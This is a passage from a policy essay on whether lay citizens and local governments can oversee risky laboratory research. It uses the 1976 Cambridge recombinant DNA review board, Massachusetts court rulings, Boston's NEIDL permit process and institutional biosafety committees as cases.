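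The board had little formal power. It could ask for laboratory plans and, through its chair, for reports from the two universities' biohazard committees, but Sullivan gave it no power to compel an answer. It needed his approval to hire scientific consultants or use city employees as advisers. He also asked the universities to admit the health commissioner to their committees' meetings and send him their minutes. Daniel Branton, who headed Harvard's committee, told Cramer that he welcomed this. The universities were probably reluctant to refuse during the moratorium, since they needed a decision from the city before they could begin P3 work.

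Sullivan gave the board two months, but it took more than four. According to The Harvard Crimson, it heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and then deliberated for 25 hours. The board probably met twice a week, as Distillations reports, which would mean about 35 sessions of just under three hours each. Park and Thacher call the meetings "biweekly", which could also mean fortnightly, but fortnightly meetings would have had to last more than ten hours each.

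Some sessions were public and others closed. Witnesses included NIH officials, well-known advocates of the research, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People, so the board heard from people Harvard might not have put forward. Park and Thacher think local dissenters were essential, because without them the members would not have seen how far the experts disagreed. They also note that the board avoided a hierarchy and that every member helped decide which issues remained unresolved. This matters because the board had only one infectious-disease specialist, and the other members might easily have left the hard questions to that person.

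Krimsky's account as a member, which Park and Thacher printed with their article, best shows how the board handled this testimony. Supporters of the research often told the board that the research carried no risk. Members noticed that many of these claims rested on analogy, evolutionary theory or long extrapolations from a few results rather than on hard data. Some members also doubted that results from tests under ideal conditions would hold in a working laboratory. For instance, a witness might show that a weakened strain dies quickly in a controlled trial, but this would leave open what happens when a tired student spills it.

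People without scientific training can go some way toward telling a good estimate from a bad one by asking what it is based on, who has tested it and under what conditions. But a weakly supported estimate may still be right, and many of the reassuring claims that the board distrusted turned out to be correct.

The board borrowed its standard of proof from the criminal courts. Scheffler calls the board a kind of citizens' court and reports that the research had to be proven safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt". This put a heavy burden on the universities, but a lighter one than Vellucci's demand for a complete guarantee, because a juror can convict even if some far-fetched doubt remains. Applied strictly, the standard might still have stopped the research, since NIH itself admitted that its confidence rested on scientists' judgement. The board seems to have met its standard by adding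 safeguards until the remaining doubts no longer looked reasonable.

The board's report said that gene splicing raised "profound philosophical issues", such as whether all knowledge is worth pursuing, but declared them outside the board's charge and left them to a wider public debate. The board held that citizens should settle them, writing that scientific knowledge could not justify a risk to the public "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks".

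Park and Thacher regretted the board's narrow scope. They wanted the board to ask who would profit from genetic engineering and what it would be used for, and to look harder at the ecological and evolutionary dangers. They had a point about ecology, because whether an escaped organism could establish itself was also part of the public health question. But keeping to safety gave the board a question it could finish in four months, and it would probably not have agreed on the larger issues even with much more time.

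### What the board added and what the city enacted

Some histories date the board's report to December 1976 and others to January 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) gives both dates: the report went to the health commissioner on 21 December, and the acting commissioner reported on it to the council on 5 January. The board recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH Guidelines, with additional conditions that the ordinance took over:

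- Each institution must write a manual of its procedures for every level of containment and train all laboratory staff in preventing accidents.
- Each institution's biohazards committee must draw on several disciplines and include a representative of the technicians. It must also have at least one community member with no tie to the institution, and that person should have the approval of the city's Health Policy Board.
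- Every P3 experiment must use a specially weakened host bacterium and carrier, of at least EK2 grade.
- Laboratories must check that the host strain is pure and test the resulting organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
- Institutions must make a good-faith effort to find out whether the host organism survives in laboratory workers, including in their intestines.
- Institutions must investigate any unusual illness among these workers and report it in detail to the health commissioner.

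The National Library of Medicine identifies the technicians' seat and the compulsory training as ways Cambridge went beyond NIH. Science for the People's survey of laboratory workers had already drawn attention to poor training. The board also recommended that the federal government extend the Guidelines to industry, pay for health monitoring and keep a national register of everyone who worked with recombinant DNA. The register was a sensible precaution and would cost much less than a laboratory. Krimsky said it was meant to address hazards that take many years to appear. He thought NIH had concentrated on short-term risks, and that a register would let researchers look for a pattern of illness decades later.

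The board invented few of these safeguards. Hayes, its chairman by then, said the extra conditions came from other groups' reports. The EK2 rule began with a University of Michigan study, which proposed it for all four levels of laboratory. The university's regents then limited it to P3 and P4 to save money. In *DNA, Eventually*, Dalton also reports Hayes's explanation that the board adopted the rule because members expected that some P4 experiments might later move down to P3 laboratories and wanted a further barrier if that happened.

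This prediction was more about regulators than bacteria, and it was correct, since NIH did relax its rules. The council wrote the same caution into the ordinance, which required approval from the new Cambridge Biohazards Committee (CBC) for any experiment whose containment level NIH lowered below the one it had set in June 1976.

Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department and supported the research, thought the EK2 rule too strict. He said the board's precautions would be safe enough for P4 experiments, and he did not believe that any of the twelve other NIH-funded sites had such a rule for P3. Hayes maintained that the rule would be "not much trouble to the researcher". Local biologists soon disagreed, and David Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that the ordinance forbade research that the NIH rules allowed. The board seems to have judged the burden of its safeguards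 on researchers less well than the need for them, perhaps because Sullivan had asked it only about public health.

Vellucci still sought a ban, and on 24 January he introduced an amendment entitled "Genetic Experiments Prohibited" (City of Cambridge, 1977). The council passed all but three of the 17 amendments it considered, Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, but Vellucci's ban failed. Ackermann, who had steered the board's proposals through, said a ban could not stop the research because scientists would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town.

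The ordinance then passed on 7 February by nine votes to none, although Vellucci, who voted in favour, filed an affidavit recording his strong opposition. Park and Thacher mention that an indefinite ban on P3 and P4 work failed by 6 to 5, but the council had only nine members and could not have cast eleven votes.

The ordinance applied to all recombinant DNA experiments in the city, including those of private firms, which the NIH Guidelines did not cover. It banned any experiment that NIH considered more hazardous than P3 with EK2. This ruled out P4 work and, on a literal reading, P3 experiments for which NIH required an even weaker EK3 host. Laboratories doing P2 or P3 work had to keep out rodents and insects. The fine for a violation was $200 a day, a small sum for Harvard, but the health commissioner could also close the laboratory.

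The ordinance created the CBC, a standing committee, to enforce all this. The committee would review every proposal, visit laboratories and receive reports of violations. Its members would be the health commissioner and a deputy, the head of the Health Policy Board or someone else from that board, and at least three people appointed by the city manager. The ordinance did not require any of them to be laypeople.

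Ann Arbor, home of the University of Michigan, argued about gene splicing earlier in 1976 than Cambridge did, and Scheffler credits it with the first municipal effort at regulation. Leber, however, calls the Cambridge ordinance the first local one in the United States. Melvin Chalfen, Cambridge's new health commissioner, wrote as the ordinance took effect that he knew of no other locality in the world with such prohibitions. These claims are compatible if Ann Arbor debated regulation first but did not pass a law before Cambridge did.

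### How observers judged the board

On the night the council received the report, Wald still opposed the research and Meselson still supported it, but Dalton found that both admired the board. Wald said it had done a "highly successful job educating itself" and had shown sober judgement. Meselson approved of the spirit of the report, apart from the EK2 rule, and hoped the matter would not degenerate into politics. Wald's praise counts for more because the board had decided against him and he had no obvious reason to flatter it. He was praising the way the board had worked, though, and evidently thought its answer wrong.

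A less flattering explanation is that the more skilful side won. Looking back after fifty years, Cambridge Day observes that the scientists who favoured the research had the more polished argument, but also that the existing data supported them. The verdict alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the board responded to the polish or to the data. The board's conditions are slight evidence that it was not swayed by polish alone. Harvard and NIH scientists assured the board that the Guidelines were already more than adequate, and it did not accept this, as a panel that had merely fallen for good speakers presumably would have.

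The board may instead have simply compromised. A board that wanted to give each side something would be expected to allow the research with extra safeguards, and Park and Thacher doubted that any representative committee under worldwide attention could have taken a position far from the middle. According to Distillations, one member compared the last stage to a jury in which people reach agreement by "wearing one another out". But the board had specific reasons for at least some of its conditions. Hayes could explain the purpose of the EK2 rule, and the register of workers fits a particular kind of hazard. A board seeking compromise for its own sake would not have needed such reasons, though a clever committee might have supplied them afterwards.

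Emotion also played a part. In *The role of Pathos in the decision-making process*, Waddell (1990) concluded from the board's experience that emotional appeals are vital to science policy decisions, despite a cultural bias against them. He argued that whether people find such an appeal appropriate depends largely on the character of the audience. In *Introduction*, a preface to several papers on scientific rhetoric, Bazerman summarises an earlier version of Waddell's work more bluntly, saying that Waddell had found nonrational arguments driving the board's decisions behind a public facade of rational argument. These arguments relied on what Aristotle called ethos, the impression that a speaker's character makes, and pathos, the appeal to feeling.

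It would be a failure of competence if the board let its feelings about a witness change its estimate of how often bacteria escape. But a witness's character can also be evidence, especially for people who cannot repeat an experiment. At the council hearings, Singer said that she had been concerned about the hazards and still was, and that she regarded the Guidelines as a responsible answer to that concern. A listener could reasonably trust her more than someone who had never worried.

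Feelings also have a proper place in deciding how much risk to accept, since fear of disease and hope for a cure make the decision matter. Both sides appealed to these feelings. Harvard scientists had spoken to the council about curing cancer, and on the day Sullivan named the board, Vellucci compared the danger to the mysterious illness that had just struck a war veterans' convention in Philadelphia.

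Krimsky, the board's most influential admirer, called it a "singularly important counter-example" for anyone who doubted that citizens could grasp a technically complex debate and reach a sensible decision. But he was judging his own work. He later became a leading historian of the controversy, and both Scheffler and Distillations draw on his books.

Leber is sceptical of the whole tradition. In Leber's view, the archive at MIT, which was meant to dispel the myth of a neutral, value-free science, helped to create a new myth of Cambridge as the dramatic high point of the national debate and a role model for public participation. Leber says Krimsky's writing contributed to this myth, as did the press, Science for the People and Vellucci himself. The events were less revolutionary than later accounts made them seem. This is a fair warning about the board's reputation, but it does not apply to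 the text of the ordinance or to what Wald and Meselson said on the night.

### What one verdict can establish

The experiments that the board allowed have caused no known public health crisis in the fifty years since. This doesn't show that the board judged well, because a board that understood nothing and simply deferred to NIH would also have approved them. The evidence for competence has to come from what a deferential board would have done differently. The Cambridge board sought out opposing witnesses, doubted thinly supported claims, and set conditions that it could explain.

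Those conditions turned out to be mostly unnecessary, but the scientists at Asilomar had also been too cautious, so this hardly counts against lay judgement in particular.

The board's unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks, because its eight members heard the same testimony and talked for 25 hours, so they did not reach their conclusions independently. They were also tested only on a case in which permission turned out to be safe. Nobody knows whether the same board would have recognised a dangerous experiment and stopped it over the objections of two great universities. The ban on work above P3 and EK2 doesn't settle this, since nobody has shown that the forbidden experiments would have done harm.

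Krimsky's word "counter-example" is therefore about right. One success refutes the claim that lay people can never judge such a matter, but it doesn't show how often they will. Conditions in Cambridge were also unusually good. Expert critics lived within walking distance, the moratorium gave the members time, and Sullivan had chosen them with some care. Park and Thacher, who supported the board, thought its success depended on prerequisites that are "rarely achievable". In a town where every biologist works for the laboratory under review, an equally able board might hear only one side and never discover what it had missed.

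The members' knowledge did not pass automatically to their successors. Dahl (1977), in *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*, reported that three former members came one evening in December 1977 to advise the new CBC, on which none of them sat. Its chairman, Donald Dressler, asked for "guidance and help as to what our role should be". Hayes suggested inspecting laboratories and occasionally sitting in on the universities' own committees, while Krimsky wanted better training for laboratory workers and clearer explanations for the public. By then the ordinance had been in force for ten months, and the CBC, which had to review every recombinant DNA proposal in the city, was still working out its role.

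## Legal authority and Boston's high-containment laboratory

The Cambridge board of 1976 depended on the universities' cooperation. Premise 4 is the stronger claim that a local body can get the facts and enforce its decision even when the laboratory objects. In Massachusetts, laboratory operators have taken two disputes with local opponents to the state's highest court and lost both.

### A city's power over public health

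Paul Revere became chairman of Boston's board of health in 1799. Sbarra (2022), in *Massachusetts Specific Public Health Law*, calls it the first in the country. A modern board gets its powers from a few short provisions of state law. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 31*, a board may "make reasonable health regulations". It must publish a summary of them in a local newspaper, but the section requires a public hearing only for certain rules about sewage. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 122* requires the board to investigate nuisances and causes of sickness and to "destroy, remove or prevent" them. Section 143 of the same chapter lets it ban a trade that may harm the inhabitants.

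A city therefore doesn't need a special law on gene splicing or viruses, because it can treat a laboratory like any other business that might make people ill. In 1946 the state's high court relied on Section 143 to uphold a ban on painting trucks in Revere. According to a manual from the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, the courts also accept local rules that are stricter than the state's, unless they conflict with state law or state law specifically preempts (displaces) them.

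### The Arthur D. Little ruling

A Cambridge case tested whether this power holds against the federal government. The company Arthur D. Little had contracts with the US Department of Defense to test small quantities of chemical warfare agents. It began the tests in autumn 1983 at a laboratory within several hundred feet of a residential neighbourhood. The laboratory met every applicable federal and state standard, and the company had spent about $1 million on it with the city's knowledge and approval.

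In March 1984 Cambridge's commissioner of health and hospitals, who held a board of health's powers under Sections 31 and 143, banned the testing, storage, transport and disposal of three nerve agents (soman, sarin and VX) and two blister agents (mustard and lewisite) within the city. The ban was to last until he had reviewed two studies, one by outside consultants and one by a Scientific Advisory Committee.

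Both the committee and a senior consultant thought a release was unlikely but possible. The consultants would not say whether the hazard was acceptable, because that depended on matters such as whether people had chosen the risk and what benefits came with it. But the committee found that the benefits did not justify lethal risks to the public, and most of its members thought any such work in the city was unacceptable. The commissioner renewed the ban that September.

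The company sued, and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the ban in *Arthur D. Little, Inc. v. Commissioner of Health & Hospitals* (1985). The company argued that the Constitution leaves national defence to the federal government. The judges agreed but saw only a "speculative and indirect" effect on defence, since the Department could do the research elsewhere. The company replied that other towns might copy Cambridge until nowhere was left. The judges found this too hypothetical and added that the Department could always use its own military bases.

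Congress had not displaced local rules either. Only one of the federal statutes that the company cited restricted its testing, and that one concerned experiments on human subjects. The contracts conflicted with the ban, but the judges found no authority for treating a contract as federal law. Doing so would have let the Department excuse its contractors from local safety rules just by signing an agreement.

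The court also made such bans hard to challenge. The commissioner did not have to hold a hearing or make findings of fact. The company had to show that no conceivable ground could support the ban, and the judges would defer to the commissioner if the need for it was "fairly debatable".

Justice Lynch dissented on this last point. He noted that the city had commissioned its studies after announcing the ban, when it already had a strong incentive to justify it. The studies also did not account for the company's commitment to keep much smaller amounts on site. He observed that a reasonable person could call virtually anything "not impossible", and he wanted the city to produce evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate.

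Lynch's criticism is a good one. Under the majority's test, a city has great power and judges do not check how well it reasons, so they would uphold a foolish ban almost as readily as a wise one. Someone inside the city therefore has to examine the quality of the decision, which makes the competence of any lay oversight board more important.

Congress could take this authority away by passing a law, and the judges contrasted chemical weapons research with nuclear energy, which federal law regulates comprehensively. The authority also belonged to a health official. The advisory committee could strengthen his case in court but could not have closed the laboratory itself.

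### Residents take the NEIDL to court

In October 2002 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a part of NIH, invited proposals for a laboratory to study extremely dangerous pathogens. The Boston University Medical Center applied in 2003 with a site on Albany Street, in the city's South End and Roxbury neighbourhoods. NIAID granted it $128 million that September. The resulting National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories (NEIDL) include a BSL-4 laboratory. The country had only three others at the time.

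State law required the developers, a partnership tied to the university and its hospital, to report on the environmental effects of the larger building project. They had begun this process in 1999, before the laboratory was part of the plan, and a state official told them they did not have to expand the study. Their draft report of September 2003 covered traffic, shadows and solar glare. It did not discuss the research, and it mentioned the laboratory's safety and security needs only to explain why a plot once meant for a hotel would be used for something else.

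Alternatives for Community & Environment, a Roxbury organisation, objected in a letter that nobody could judge the project's effects from such a report. The group also asked about sites in less crowded places. The state's Secretary of Environmental Affairs then told the developers to analyse a "worst case" accident and respond to the letter.

The developers' worst case was an anthrax accident in which someone drops a container, ten billion spores escape into the air and every containment system fails. They calculated that the most exposed person outside would breathe in 0.0024 of a spore, so they put the risk at practically zero. The Secretary accepted the final report in November 2004.

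The calculation modeled spores leaving through an exhaust pipe and left out contagion. Commenters on the report had pointed out that anthrax does not spread from person to person, but other organisms planned for the laboratory do. The model could not show what would happen if an infected worker took the bus home. Ten residents sued over this omission and because the developers had never considered another site.

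The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ruled for the residents in *Allen v. Boston Redevelopment Authority* (2007), though their prospects had not looked good at the hearing that September. *Judge's remarks irk BU biolab opponents* (Smith, 2007) reported that the state's chief justice had characterised their campaign there as a not-in-my-backyard squabble. The court held that the Secretary had acted arbitrarily by asking for a report that covered a worst case and other sites, then approving one that covered neither properly. The judges also noted that Boston's road tunnels are closed to vehicles carrying infectious material, so deliveries would probably go through neighbourhood streets.

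The ruling set aside the approval of a report but did not forbid the laboratory. Justice Cordy, who agreed with the result, stressed that the law doesn't oblige every developer to study remote disasters. The Secretary had erred by demanding a study and not getting it. The residents' letter had force in court largely because a state official had told the developers to answer it. A new study was already well under way by the time of the ruling, because a lower court had reached the same conclusion in August 2006 and the Secretary had ordered a supplementary report that September.

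Some of the residents and the Conservation Law Foundation had also sued NIH in May 2006. NIH, not a federal judge, initiated the later federal risk assessment. It announced further studies in September 2006, a month after the lower state court had found the developers' report inadequate. The federal judge then put off her decision until NIH had finished, as the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts recounts in *Allen et al v. National Institutes of Health et al* (2013).

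In November 2007, a committee of eleven experts from the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, reviewed NIH's first draft and called it "not sound and credible". The committee found that NIH had not developed the worst cases thoroughly or given enough information to compare the sites. NIH then appointed a second panel, of sixteen experts, and spent four more years on the work.

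The final assessment of July 2012 ran to 2,700 pages. It covered 13 pathogens and compared Boston with a suburban site in Massachusetts and a rural one in New Hampshire. It considered laboratory accidents, road accidents, earthquakes and terrorism, and put the risk to the public at "extremely low, or beyond reasonably foreseeable". Infections or deaths were generally slightly more likely in Boston than at the other two sites. Both expert groups had approved the method, and in September 2013 the judge ruled for NIH.

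The residents won a much better analysis, but the laboratory stayed where it was. They and the judges could see that the original study of a contagious-disease laboratory had left out contagion. Judging the replacement study took specialists, and the National Research Council's experts did this without regard to NIH's wish to move on. Neither group could have done the other's job well. The experts came in only after the lawsuits had led NIH to look at the risks again.

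The case also showed a weakness in relying on what a developer reports. Three researchers in a BSL-2 laboratory at the Medical Center caught tularaemia, or rabbit fever, from bacteria they were working with. In 2004 the Secretary approved the final report, which covered laboratory safety, without knowing about the infection. A state laboratory had confirmed it three days earlier, but the developers did not tell her until February 2005. She found no evidence that they had concealed anything, and the disease does not spread between people.

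### What a Boston permit requires

The city wrote its own rules while these cases were going on. The Boston Public Health Commission, the city's health agency, issued its *Biological Laboratory Regulations* (2006) and revised them in 2019. They apply to every BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratory in Boston, whoever pays for it, and now also cover rDNA work at BSL-2 and above. An operator must hold a permit from the Commission and renew it every year.

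To apply for a permit for BSL-3 or BSL-4 work, an institution submits a safety manual, its training and inspection procedures, and plans for emergencies, security, transport and waste. It also lists its key staff and the members of its institutional biosafety committee. City inspectors may read any document about the laboratory's operations and visit at any reasonable time, with or without warning. If the laboratory refuses either, the Commission can fine it or suspend its permit at once. The fine for each violation is $1,000 a day. If a violation threatens public health, the Commission's executive director can close the laboratory immediately and hold the hearing afterwards.

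A laboratory must immediately report serious accidents and illnesses, and the failure of any major mechanical system. The regulations also ban secret research on high-risk organisms, and an operator that withholds information from the city because it is classified loses its permit. These last two rules largely meet the information test because they exclude research that the city is not allowed to know about.

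However, the Commission keeps details of the organisms, their location and the security measures confidential where disclosure could endanger the public. That is sensible for Ebola virus, but it means that most neighbours have to trust the few people who have seen the documents.

The institution's own biosafety committee first reviews each new BSL-3 or BSL-4 project. The institution then sends the details to the Commission at least 30 days before work begins. The executive director decides on both kinds of project, though a BSL-4 project must also go to the Boston Biosafety Committee, a city body of scientists and residents. The director appoints that committee's members and either chairs it or picks the chair. Members serve for two years, and the director can remove them only for cause.

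Boston thus has a strong regulator with a weak citizens' committee attached. The committee ranks at about "placation" on Arnstein's ladder of participation, one rung below "partnership".

The line between BSL-3 and BSL-4 is also a doubtful guide to which projects residents should see. National Research Council experts had warned that some BSL-3 organisms may pose a greater risk than BSL-4 ones. An organism belongs in BSL-4 because it causes a deadly disease with no treatment, even if it spreads poorly. The 1918 influenza virus and the first SARS coronavirus can travel through the air, but they are BSL-3 organisms. The rules therefore don't require the committee to look at projects on these viruses, though it must look at every Ebola project.

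### What the Boston Biosafety Committee changed

The Commission convened the committee in October 2013 to examine Boston University's application for BSL-4 work. Five of its eleven members came from the community (Muchohi and Farland, 2018, *Permitting Process of Biosafety Level 4 Facility*). The others included research scientists, biosafety officers and an occupational physician.

Farland (2015), in *NEIDL Biosafety Level 4 Permit Application*, described how the committee worked. It went through the application's 18 documents in eleven meetings, or twelve according to a 2018 city presentation. Commission staff introduced each section, and two members were assigned to review and comment on it. The comments went to the university, which revised the document and sent it back until the committee thought it was ready to use.

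This was real work, and the university had to respond to it. But Farland, who ran the city's biological safety programme, did not list the edits or say whether a scientist or a resident had asked for them. Nobody can tell from his account what the five community members added. The committee's conditions are easier to trace. In March 2015 it recommended approval on these terms:

- The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) must approve the laboratory first.
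- The university must have facilities and plans for isolating anyone exposed to a pathogen, to the Commission's satisfaction.
- It must show that staff have had training in the written procedures.
- It must get the Commission's approval of a procedure for one type of airtight safety cabinet before using it.
- It must notify the City Council and the executive director 30 days before starting any new BSL-4 project.

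The first condition added little, because the university needed federal approval anyway. The second led to the renovation of a patient isolation unit and the training of its staff, which Muchohi and Farland later named among the reasons the permit took so long. The last gave elected councillors a warning that the regulations did not otherwise require.

The committee also recognised the limits of its knowledge and asked for a consultant who knew more about BSL-4, and the Commission hired one in 2016. This consultant worked for the Commission, whereas the residents' council in Philadelphia paid for its own planners.

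| Date | Step | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Approves BSL-2 research at the NEIDL | Boston Public Health Commission |
| October 2013 | Approves BSL-3 research | Boston Public Health Commission |
| March 2015 | Recommends BSL-4 approval with conditions | Boston Biosafety Committee |
| December 2016 | Approves BSL-4 research | CDC |
| December 2017 | Approves BSL-4 research | Boston Public Health Commission |
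| August 2018 | Moves the first BSL-4 organisms in | Boston University |

The year between the two BSL-4 approvals is the best evidence of local authority in the case. The university had federal permission and a finished building, but the Commission could still keep it from starting, and the delay held back research. City councillors had meanwhile proposed ordinances to ban BSL-4 research, but the permit went ahead.

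The Commission's staff did much of the technical checking. They ran emergency drills with other city agencies and trained in the pressurised suits that BSL-4 scientists wear. In 2016 the Commission approved a project that used complete DNA copies of the genomes of some of the most dangerous viruses. A laboratory could use such copies to make a virus. The approval came with recommendations. In its reply, Boston University (2016) agreed to log visitors and to send the city its annual inventory. The Commission had also asked for copies of the operating procedures and training records, but the university offered only to keep them "available on site for review as needed". The city could still inspect them, so the change mainly made access less convenient, but the university evidently thought it did not have to follow a recommendation in full.

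In 2018 the committee helped loosen Boston's long-standing ban on rDNA work at BSL-4, which was similar to the ban in Cambridge's 1977 ordinance. Scientists at the NEIDL wanted to make Ebola and Marburg viruses that glow, a technique the CDC had recommended for testing whether a virus is dead. The committee supported the project, according to *Boston Biosafety Update* (Muchohi, McAdam and McCann, 2018). It advised the city to replace the general ban with a review of each such project rather than grant a one-off exception, and the Commission wrote this into the revised regulations.

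The advice was reasonable, because a ban on a technique is a crude way to control risk when someone reviews every experiment. But it replaced a fixed rule with the judgement of an official and an advisory committee, so more now depends on whether that committee does its job. The Boston Public Health Commission's *Biological Safety* page gives mixed evidence on this. The committee is supposed to meet quarterly, and members can expect to spend about five hours a month on the work. The city postponed the October 2025 meeting and was still advertising for community members. It preferred people from the South End, Fenway and Chinatown, and did not mention Roxbury, although some of the residents who sued lived there.

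Those plaintiffs changed the NEIDL's review more than the committee's lay members can be shown to have done. They had no seat, no permit power and no access to confidential papers, but they had a legal right to a proper environmental report and a court willing to enforce it. The committee came later and worked on the terms of a laboratory whose location was already settled.

### The coronavirus experiment of 2022

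In October 2022 scientists at the NEIDL described a chimeric coronavirus, made by putting the spike protein of the omicron variant onto the original virus from early 2020. They wanted to find out whether the spike made omicron milder. The Daily Mail, a British newspaper, reported a new deadly strain with an "80 percent kill rate", and other outlets repeated the story.

The figure was for a type of mouse highly susceptible to the virus. Gillum and Vogel (2022) point out that the original strain killed all of these mice, so the new one was less deadly than the virus it was built on. Boston University therefore denied that this was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. But omicron causes only very mild disease in the same mice. Whether the scientists had made a virus more dangerous depends on which parent it is compared with, and the university compared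 it with the deadlier one.

The university's institutional biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had approved the work in advance, according to *NEIDL Researchers Refute UK Article about COVID Strain* (2022), an article in The Brink, which the university publishes. The experiment took place at BSL-3, so the city's rules did not require the Boston Biosafety Committee to review it.

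Offord reported in *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus* that NIAID had not known the project involved a chimeric strain. Emily Erbelding, who directed the relevant division there, said the scientists' grant application had not specified the direction their research took. According to McKnight's Senior Living, she also said they had not made clear that the experiments might enhance the virus. The university answered that it had no duty to tell the agency, because it had paid for the experiments itself and federal money had only helped to develop the tools. The research team's director conceded that the rules were "a murky world".

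CBS News reported that NIH had begun to examine whether its grants policy applied to the experiments and whether they should have gone to a federal expert group first. On 20 October, NIH asked the university to explain why the paper cited five NIH grants. The university replied that two of the citations were correct and three were mistakes, according to *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request after False Stories* in The Brink. The reply did not settle whether anyone in the federal government should have seen the plan. In *Lab Manipulations of Covid Virus Fall Under Murky Government Rules*, Zimmer thought the uproar revealed shortcomings in federal policy more than a dangerous experiment.

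On premise 4, the episode counts in favour of local permits. What the federal funder knew depended on what it had paid for, the same gap that left private companies outside the NIH Guidelines in 1976. Boston's permit requirement is based on a laboratory's location, so the project needed the city's approval regardless of who funded it.

However, the Commission could have approved the study without asking whether the knowledge was worth the risk. The city's rules forbid work that could make a high-risk organism more harmful only when it has no peaceful purpose, and this study plainly had one. CBS News noted in *What's going on with the BU biolab COVID experiments?* that the Commission afterwards checked whether the laboratory had followed its safety protocols, which is a separate question from whether the study was worth the risk.

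Alina Chan, a gene-therapy researcher who lived in Boston, told CBS News she wanted to know what else the NEIDL was doing. She asked whether a small group should be able to approve the riskiest experiments in a major city, or whether the public should hear about them first. Nicholas Evans, an ethicist who had criticised other laboratories, thought this experiment was routine and the NEIDL a model of good practice. Both may be right, because people living near a well-run laboratory can still first learn about an experiment from an inaccurate newspaper report.

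### A committee without a permit in Frederick

Frederick, Maryland, shows what a community body can do without a permit system. The city is home to Fort Detrick, an Army base with laboratories for dangerous pathogens. The National Research Council found widespread but not universal concern among residents when the Army planned to expand the laboratories (*Communications and Cooperation with the Public*, 2010). The city and county set up the Containment Laboratory Community Advisory Committee that autumn. It had seven voting members (Eckstein, *Containment laboratory committee weighs public opinion*, 2011). The laboratories' representative could not vote, a point that local politicians had debated (Frederick News-Post, *County, city to establish lab advisory board*).

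This committee was formally more independent than Boston's, because elected local governments created it and the laboratories had no vote. The Associated Press article *Panel Seeks Public Views On Md. Biodefense Labs* describes its task as improving communication and making recommendations to federal and military officials. It could not demand documents, inspect laboratories or delay experiments.

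By 2012 the Containment Lab Community Advisory Committee was holding monthly meetings on local television, which made its discussions easier to follow than Boston's. McCarthy (2011) wrote in *Local research lab watchdog group marks one year* that the committee was still seeking more accountability from the laboratories after its first year. In a letter published with Frederick County's *Notice of Comment Period Extension for Fort Detrick* (2025), a founding member recalled that getting information from the base had been "a challenge".

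Ten years after the Frederick Containment Laboratory Community Advisory Committee began, the state still did not know where some private laboratories were. The committee's *Testimony on House Bill 580* (2020) supported a state bill that would make certain BSL-3 laboratories identify themselves to state officials. The bill covered laboratories outside the federal controls on the most dangerous organisms. Boston required any such laboratory to notify the city before opening.

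By October 2023 the committee was struggling to keep going. Its agenda that month included three resignations, unapproved minutes from April and July 2022, a discussion of annual reports for 2019 to 2021, and "potential meetings with Fort Detrick leadership". Members have less reason to give up their evenings when they can't change anything, but Boston's trouble finding residents suggests that a permit system alone doesn't solve this problem.

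Frederick could not simply have applied rules like Boston's to the Army's laboratories. Massachusetts judges let Cambridge ban nerve gas partly because the Department of Defense could still do the research on its own bases, which they accepted were under federal control. A city has strong public-health powers over universities and contractors, but those powers mostly do not extend to military bases.

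## Community members on institutional biosafety committees

Few American towns have followed Boston and Cambridge in regulating laboratories. But nearly every research university has an institutional biosafety committee (IBC), because NIH requires one as a condition of its grants for rDNA work. On paper, the committee's outside members can vote on the experiment itself, which Frederick's advisory committee never could. Whether that vote amounts to oversight depends on who the outside members are and how many other people vote.

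### Who gets the seats

According to NIH's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) of Interest to IBCs*, a committee must have at least five members. At least two must have no other tie to the institution, and they represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. The institution chooses all the members, including these two, and NIH's *Tool for the Self-Assessment of the Institutional Biosafety Committee* (2009) advises that a senior official make the appointments. This counts against the committees on the test of independence. Cambridge's 1977 ordinance addressed the problem by giving the city's Health Policy Board a say in choosing the community member.

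NIH doesn't allow visiting professors to serve as community members, even if someone else pays them, or anyone whose employer does business with the institution. It suggests local health officials, schoolteachers, estate agents and members of churches. But the rule restricts members' affiliation, not their training, so a biologist from another university in town qualifies. The roster at Stony Brook University lists one non-affiliated member under biochemistry, molecular biology and biotechnology, and another under plant biology.

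The boards that review research on human subjects fill community seats in the same way. In *Community Member's Perspective*, Butcher (2020) describes taking such a seat at the Ochsner hospital system after more than 50 years as a research scientist, some of them at Ochsner. A member with that background is difficult to mislead but is not a layperson.

Some institutions hire a company to run their committee. *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022), an investigation by the online science magazine Undark, found that three companies ran more than 1,000 IBCs between them. One of them, Advarra, has community members in every major American city whom it can call on at short notice, and it aims to review a proposal within six business days. Members at another company earn about $150 a meeting.

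David Gillum, a past president of the main professional body for biosafety specialists, told Undark that companies had asked him to serve as a community member on their biosafety committees. He wondered whether these committees truly represent the community, though he thought they met NIH's requirements. Advarra's head of biosafety responded that nobody's pay depends on the decision. That addresses the concern that votes are bought, but a resident who joins at short notice may still know little about the laboratory or what its neighbours think of it.

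Committee members review the applications themselves. Zach Adelman, who chaired the committee at Virginia Tech, handled applications of 50 to 100 pages and gave each one to members with the relevant expertise. This divides the work sensibly, but a lay member may know many experiments mainly from a colleague's summary. The public is entitled only to the minutes, the list of members and their biographical sketches, and the institution may black out trade secrets and security details. A community member may therefore learn things she can't pass on to her neighbours.

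### What two votes can do

Suppose a committee has twelve members, two of them outsiders, and approval takes a majority of seven votes. However the outsiders vote, a project passes if at least seven of the ten insiders support it and fails if four or fewer do. The outsiders can change the result only when five or six insiders are in favour.

Splits like that are probably rare. The General Accounting Office, which investigates government programmes for Congress, surveyed the chairs of these committees. According to its *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987), 93 per cent of chairs at public-sector institutions and 98 per cent at companies said their committees rarely or never refused a proposal.

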